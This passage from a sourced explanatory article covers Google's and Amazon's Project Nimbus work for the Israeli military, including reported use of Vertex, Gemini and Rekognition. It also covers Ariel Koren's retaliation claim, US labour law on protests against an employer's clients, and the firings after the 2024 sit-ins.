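The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*, published in January 2025, describes later documents showing that Israel's Ministry of Defense urgently sought more access to Vertex in the weeks after 7 October 2023. Vertex is a Google service for applying AI to a customer's own data. An employee in Google's cloud division pressed the request internally and warned that the military would turn to Amazon if Google was slow. In mid-November the employee thanked a colleague for helping to handle it. Google was dealing with the request at about the time it told Engadget that Nimbus was for ministries such as finance and healthcare.

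More requests followed in 2024. In November an employee sought access to Gemini, Google's main AI model, because the military wanted to build an assistant that could process documents and audio. The documents do not show how the military used any of these tools, and some of the work may have been clerical. They are strong evidence that Google knowingly helped the military use its AI, but they do not establish that the AI contributed to an attack or whether every request fell under Nimbus. Google, Amazon and the Israeli military declined to comment. An employee told The Washington Post that in the summer of 2024 more than 100 colleagues had asked managers and the human rights team to review the military work, and that the company ignored them.

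Early in 2024 Gaby Portnoy, who led Israel's National Cyber Directorate, came closer to confirming that Nimbus had a role in combat. He told a conference that thanks to the Nimbus cloud "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting", and that these played a significant part in the victory. He refused to elaborate and, in the remarks reported, named neither company, so it is unclear whether Google's half of the contract or Amazon's was involved.

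A former employee made a more specific allegation about Google in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a support request that Google received in July 2024 from an Israeli military email address. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint calls a military contractor. The sender wanted Gemini to be more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the sender later said the problem had resolved itself.

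Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. Google's published price for tracking objects with its video analysis service is 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes, which are free. At similar prices, $200 would cover nearly 39 hours of footage a month, too little for a large surveillance programme but enough for a serious trial. Google defended itself by citing the small scale of the work rather than arguing that the AI Principles did not cover customers, which suggests that by 2026 it accepted that they had applied to its help for a cloud customer. The complaint linked the work to Gaza without specific evidence, and nobody has shown that the account belonged to Nimbus. CloudEx and the Israeli military did not respond.

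The military has also reportedly used Google Photos, a consumer service for storing pictures, to identify people in Gaza. An Israeli official told The New York Times that it worked better than the alternatives, according to The Intercept (2024). Anybody can open a Google Photos account, so this use is not evidence of what Nimbus covers.

### Military use of Amazon's services

The most detailed evidence of surveillance on a Nimbus supplier's cloud concerns Amazon. According to the digital rights group EFF, an August 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call found that the Israeli military was storing intelligence on AWS because it had collected more data on Palestinians in Gaza than its own servers could hold.

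The Guardian's report of November 2026 added evidence about facial recognition. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a military department called Rolling Stone told Amazon in early 2024 that it was uploading the photographs to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software. Rekognition compares one face with another, which the version of Cloud Vision in the 2022 training materials did not do. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) describes the department's database, which holds family details, work permits, records of checkpoint crossings and the identity-card photographs taken of Palestinians at age 16. The military also photographed displaced people at temporary checkpoints in Gaza, but it is unknown how many of those pictures were among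 the 3.5 million.

It is also unclear whether the project ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of coverage in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The documents do not show that Rekognition determined any particular arrest or detention, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

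Writing for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, Truzman (2026) criticises the report in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*. Truzman points out that The Guardian cited cases in which facial recognition had wrongly marked civilians in Gaza as militants, although those errors came from a program by the Israeli company Corsight that the military used alongside Google Photos. The correction is fair, and it means there is no published evidence of how accurate Rekognition was when the military used it. Truzman also notes that The Guardian traced Amazon's relationship with the military to Nimbus, and that the military was moving large amounts of data to AWS for months before October 2023. The upload was therefore probably made under Nimbus, though this is an inference.

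Some Israeli use of Rekognition was separate from this project. Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead* describes an effort that volunteers began in October 2023. They compared faces in videos of the Hamas attack with photographs from families and the government, and identified about 60 missing people.

The Israeli military refused to discuss its operational contracts with The Jerusalem Post. AWS denied an allegation that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices and said it could not see customers' work. Google, by contrast, had described what the contract was for. For public-safety uses of Rekognition, Amazon recommends a similarity score of at least 99 per cent and a human check before anyone acts on a match. If AWS cannot see the work, it cannot tell whether the military followed that advice.

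## Ariel Koren's resignation and the claim of retaliation

In the autumn of 2021, only two Google employees, Ariel Koren and Gabriel Schubiner, criticised Project Nimbus in the press under their own names. Early that November, Koren's manager told her that her job was moving from San Francisco to São Paulo and that she would lose it if she did not go. Koren said Google was punishing her for her activism. Google denied it, and the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that investigates such charges, dismissed her case. She resigned in August 2022.

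### What the law counts as retaliation

In everyday speech, retaliation is any action an employer takes against a worker for complaining, organising or protesting. Federal labour law forbids only some of it. A worker's case needs four elements:

- **Protected activity:** the worker did something that the law protects.
- **Knowledge:** the employer knew about it.
- **An adverse act:** the employer harmed the worker, for example by a dismissal, a demotion or a forced transfer.
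- **A causal link:** the employer did so because of the protected activity.

Even then, the employer can win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

US labor law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. This plainly covers a campaign for better pay or safer work, but lawyers dispute whether it covers a protest against the employer's choice of customer. Bloomberg's *Google Says Staff Have No Right to Protest Its Choice of Clients* describes the opening of a trial in August 2021, two months before the Nimbus letter appeared. The trial concerned five employees whom Google had fired, some of whom had petitioned against its work with the US border agency. Google said it had fired them for breaking data security rules. Its lawyer added that firing them for protesting against a customer would also have been legal, and that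 he knew of no NLRB decision to the contrary in eight decades. An NLRB lawyer replied that Google's stated commitment to ethics was a key reason these employees had chosen to work there. The NLRB's prosecutors had dropped three of the five claims under President Trump because they thought the law didn't protect the protest, but revived them under President Biden.

The agency has since moved back towards Google's view. In July 2026 its lawyers advised a regional office that Microsoft had lawfully fired two employees for holding a protest on campus against the company's cloud contracts with Israel. According to the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the protesters wanted Microsoft to cut ties with Israel and hoped to raise awareness and money for Gaza, none of which would improve their working conditions. Their invitation linked indirectly to an older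 petition that also demanded safety for Palestinian and Muslim employees, but the lawyers thought this connection too weak. They also rejected the argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation and so eventually lower its employees' pay.

This advice covered only one case, and Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, said such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently. According to the email itself, a protest can keep its protection under existing NLRB decisions when improving working conditions is only one of its aims.

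The open letter of October 2021 probably would not have met even that standard, because its demands concerned contracts. Koren had a stronger basis for a retaliation claim in her March 2021 report to human resources, which alleged harassment and discrimination by a member of her team, because separate anti-discrimination laws protect employees who make such reports. She later named that report as a second motive for retaliation.

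### From the open letter to the resignation

Koren marketed Google's educational products in Latin America. She had worked from Mexico City for two years when, at the start of the pandemic, Google let her move to San Francisco, where her partner lived. The Los Angeles Times' *A worker objected to Google's Israel military contract* (2022) reports that she had tentative plans to return to Mexico City. She said none of the team's leaders had ever mentioned Brazil.

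In July 2021 Koren went on disability leave for depression, anxiety and burnout. While on leave she helped lead the drafting of the October letter and, two weeks before she was due back, criticised Nimbus on MSNBC, according to Jordan News' *Google employee who played key role in protest of contract with Israel*, a reprint of a New York Times article. She later told Democracy Now! that she first spoke out in November, which must be a slip, since the letter appeared on 12 October and she was back at work by early November.

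By her account, she joined a video call on her second day back, expecting a routine weekly meeting. Her manager told her that the team's business in Brazil had been growing, that her role was moving to São Paulo, and that she had 17 business days to commit to the move. Some outlets, including Jewish News in *Jewish Google manager quits in protest against Israeli data centre contract*, date this demand to March 2022, when the Los Angeles Times first reported it, but the call took place four months earlier. Much of Koren's case rests on how close together the events were, and the wrong date obscures this.

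Koren complained to human resources on 22 November and, with the help of the Alphabet Workers Union, filed a charge with the NLRB. Google began an inquiry, which delayed the move. On 14 December Anna Eshoo, who represented Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Sundar Pichai that employees had a right to object to their employer's work "without facing risk of retaliation". In February 2022 Koren went on a second disability leave and never returned. By mid-March more than 500 colleagues had signed a petition supporting her, and the number later passed 700. About 25,000 people signed a public version. Tina Wang, a program manager who helped draft the petition, said the executives who received it did not respond to its demands.

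On 30 August 2022 Koren announced in an open letter that she would leave at the end of the week because of "retaliation, a hostile environment, and illegal actions by the company".

Accounts differ on whether Koren still had to move when she resigned. Alphabet Workers Union's *Jewish Google worker forced to resign after opposing company’s $1.2 billion contract* (2022) states that Google refused to withdraw the order and left her "no choice but to move overseas or leave the company". But Botros's *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits, claiming retaliation* (2022), published in Fortune, reports that she did not have to move in the end because the São Paulo office allowed her to work remotely. Both could be true if Google reassigned the job to São Paulo without making her live there. Koren was still living in San Francisco in March, and Google would not say then whether she had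 to move. If Botros is right, she did not face a forced move when she resigned, and the union overstated her predicament.

### How strong her case was

Google knew about Koren's activism by November, because she had been on television. The legal question is whether the people who decided to move her job knew about her activism at the time.

The ultimatum was harsh enough to count as an adverse act, even if Google later softened it. According to the summary of Koren's resignation letter in Jewish Journal's *Jewish Google Employee Quits, Claiming Retaliation for Speaking Against Google-Israel Partnership* (2022), Google's human resources staff agreed that the ultimatum was "improper and harmful" but attributed it to miscommunication rather than retaliation. Google has said publicly only that its inquiry found no retaliation. That finding deserves limited weight because the company was investigating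 itself and did not publish its reasoning.

The retaliation claim therefore depends mainly on whether Google demanded that Koren move to São Paulo because of her activism. She received the demand about three weeks after the open letter appeared. She told Jordan News that a supervisor in Brazil had confirmed that the São Paulo staff were still out of their office because of the pandemic, and that the team had no in-person events planned there. It is therefore hard to see why the move was so urgent. She also said that her manager began telling colleagues she was leaving before she had answered. When she asked why, the manager replied, "You mean you actually would consider moving to Sao Paulo?" If Koren reported this correctly, her manager expected the demand to end her employment, but the remark does not show why Google made the demand. The manager did not respond to the Los Angeles Times.

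Koren told Gizmodo, in *Google Worker Claims She Was Forced to Resign After Speaking Out*, that public scrutiny had made Google "a little more creative" than simply firing its critics. That would explain the transfer it offered her, but an ordinary reorganisation would look much the same from outside. Google's stated reason was also plausible on its face, since Koren's job was to serve Latin America. JTA's *A Jewish Google employee says her activism against an Israel contract* reports that she spoke Portuguese and had family in Brazil. Schubiner, who had been just as public, still worked at Google in September 2022, which makes a general policy of removing Nimbus's opponents less likely. Google could still have singled out one critic as a warning to others, as Koren believed.

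The best evidence for Google comes from the NLRB. The Jerusalem Post found a dismissal letter that matched the details of Koren's case. The agency's officials wrote that the evidence "failed to establish the necessary causal link" and that they had found no sign of animus towards the employee. On the timing, they concluded that Google's decision to relocate the role "predated the asserted protected concerted activities", as quoted by Ini in *NYT conceals evidence on embittered Google employee*. Ini, who works for CAMERA, a group that criticises coverage of Israel, complained that The New York Times had reported the dismissal but left out this finding. Ini's criticism is fair, because the finding undercuts the most persuasive part of Koren's story. EoZ News (2022), a pro-Israel blog, went further and called her entire complaint baseless.

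The NLRB dismissed Koren's charge without ruling on it at trial. When the agency receives a charge, a regional office gathers statements and documents and decides whether the evidence justifies a prosecution. Witnesses testify before a judge only if it does and the parties do not settle. Koren's charge never reached that stage, so nobody cross-examined the people at Google who made the decision. Koren said that Google had not allowed the agency to speak to her manager.

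The published passages also do not give the date of Google's decision. Koren had been criticising Google's position on Israel since at least May 2021, when she called on the company to express solidarity with Palestinians. If the "asserted" activities were the October letter and the television interview, Google could have decided over the summer, after her earlier activism but before either of them. It could also have planned to move the job for business reasons and then set the 17-day deadline because Koren held it. Nobody has published evidence for either possibility. Based on the public evidence, Google probably did not decide to move Koren's job because of the October letter, but it has never explained why it gave her so little time.

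### The wider complaint about speech at Google

On the day Koren announced her resignation, 15 other employees released recorded testimonies, all but two of them anonymously. They said Google allowed staff to support Israel at work but warned or punished those who supported Palestinians. One said colleagues had called the phrase "Support Palestine" offensive in an internal fundraiser. Another, in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022), says human resources summoned a Palestinian colleague for wearing traditional clothing in an ID photograph.

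One employee told The New York Times that colleagues had repeatedly reported him for antisemitism. His corporate profile included the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", which he removed when Google asked him to. He said he then received a formal warning and a lower performance rating, which cost him a bonus of more than $10,000. Many Jews hear the slogan as a call to eliminate Israel, so Google's request to remove it does not by itself show bias. Showing a double standard would require evidence of how Google treated comparable pro-Israel speech.

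A later lawsuit provides one such comparison. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reproduces a judge's summary of allegations by a former employee, Skaf. In December 2023 she reported an internal message saying "Israel will prevail". Google's moderators left it up, apparently because it predated their 12 October guidance to avoid discussing the war. Skaf then posted "Palestine will prevail", and the moderators removed it and temporarily banned her. They may have applied the same cut-off date to everyone, but the result favoured one side. Skaf also said that Google had "informally flagged" her in 2021 for raising concerns about Nimbus, without officially reprimanding her. A court has yet to test these allegations.

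Koren blamed much of the problem on the Jewglers, Google's recognised group for Jewish employees. In her letter she accused it of promoting "right-wing ideologies under the guise of promoting diversity" and said its members reported critics of Israel to human resources. She gave the example of a Jewish employee who was invited to a virtual tour of Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank, and asked whether the tour would cover Israeli war crimes, a question that somebody flagged as discrimination, harassment and bullying.

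The Jerusalem Post, by contrast, reported the Jewglers' own worry that Google was doing too little about antisemitism. It described Koren's faction in the dispute over Google's donations as about 28 anti-Zionist Jews. Jewish Diaspora in Tech had 500 members by August 2022, but some were non-Jewish allies, so its size is a poor guide to opinion among Google's Jewish staff. Koren had good reason to object that the Jewglers did not represent every Jewish employee, though her own group may have represented far fewer.

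Google did not directly address the testimonies, but repeated that it prohibited retaliation and had thoroughly investigated Koren's claim. Some critics pointed out that Hamas had praised her letter, but that praise has no bearing on how Google treated her.

### The 2024 sit-ins and the charges that followed

On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They demanded that Google cancel Nimbus and deal with the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. According to a judge's description reported by Legal Newsline, more than a dozen people in Sunnyvale went to the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has his office. They taped a banner reading "Thomas Kurian, Drop Project Nimbus" inside the empty office. About ten left when security told them to go. Five stayed for hours, reading their demands on a livestream,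 until police arrested them that evening. Police arrested four more in New York.

*Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) reports that Google fired 28 employees within two days. A spokesperson quoted by Reason (2024) accused the protesters of "physically impeding other employees' work". Google then fired more workers. Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* reports that some of the workers filed a charge with the NLRB at the end of April, alleging that Google had fired or suspended about 50 people for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest.

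Some of those workers have done better in court under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination. This approach avoids the question of whether employees may protest against a customer. In September 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their Title VII claims, though HR Dive notes that she dismissed some claims under state and local law. Google had argued that the protest was too disruptive to be protected, but the judge said this depended on facts the court had not yet examined. In July 2026 a judge in New York let part of Skaf's suit proceed.

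The NLRB charge was still open in May 2026, and the agency's docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), listed no ruling. The NLRB's advice in the Microsoft case makes the charge less likely to succeed. The Google workers can argue that their protest's own demands covered harassment at work, whereas Microsoft's protesters had only linked to an old petition. The Google workers would still have to defend occupying an executive's office.
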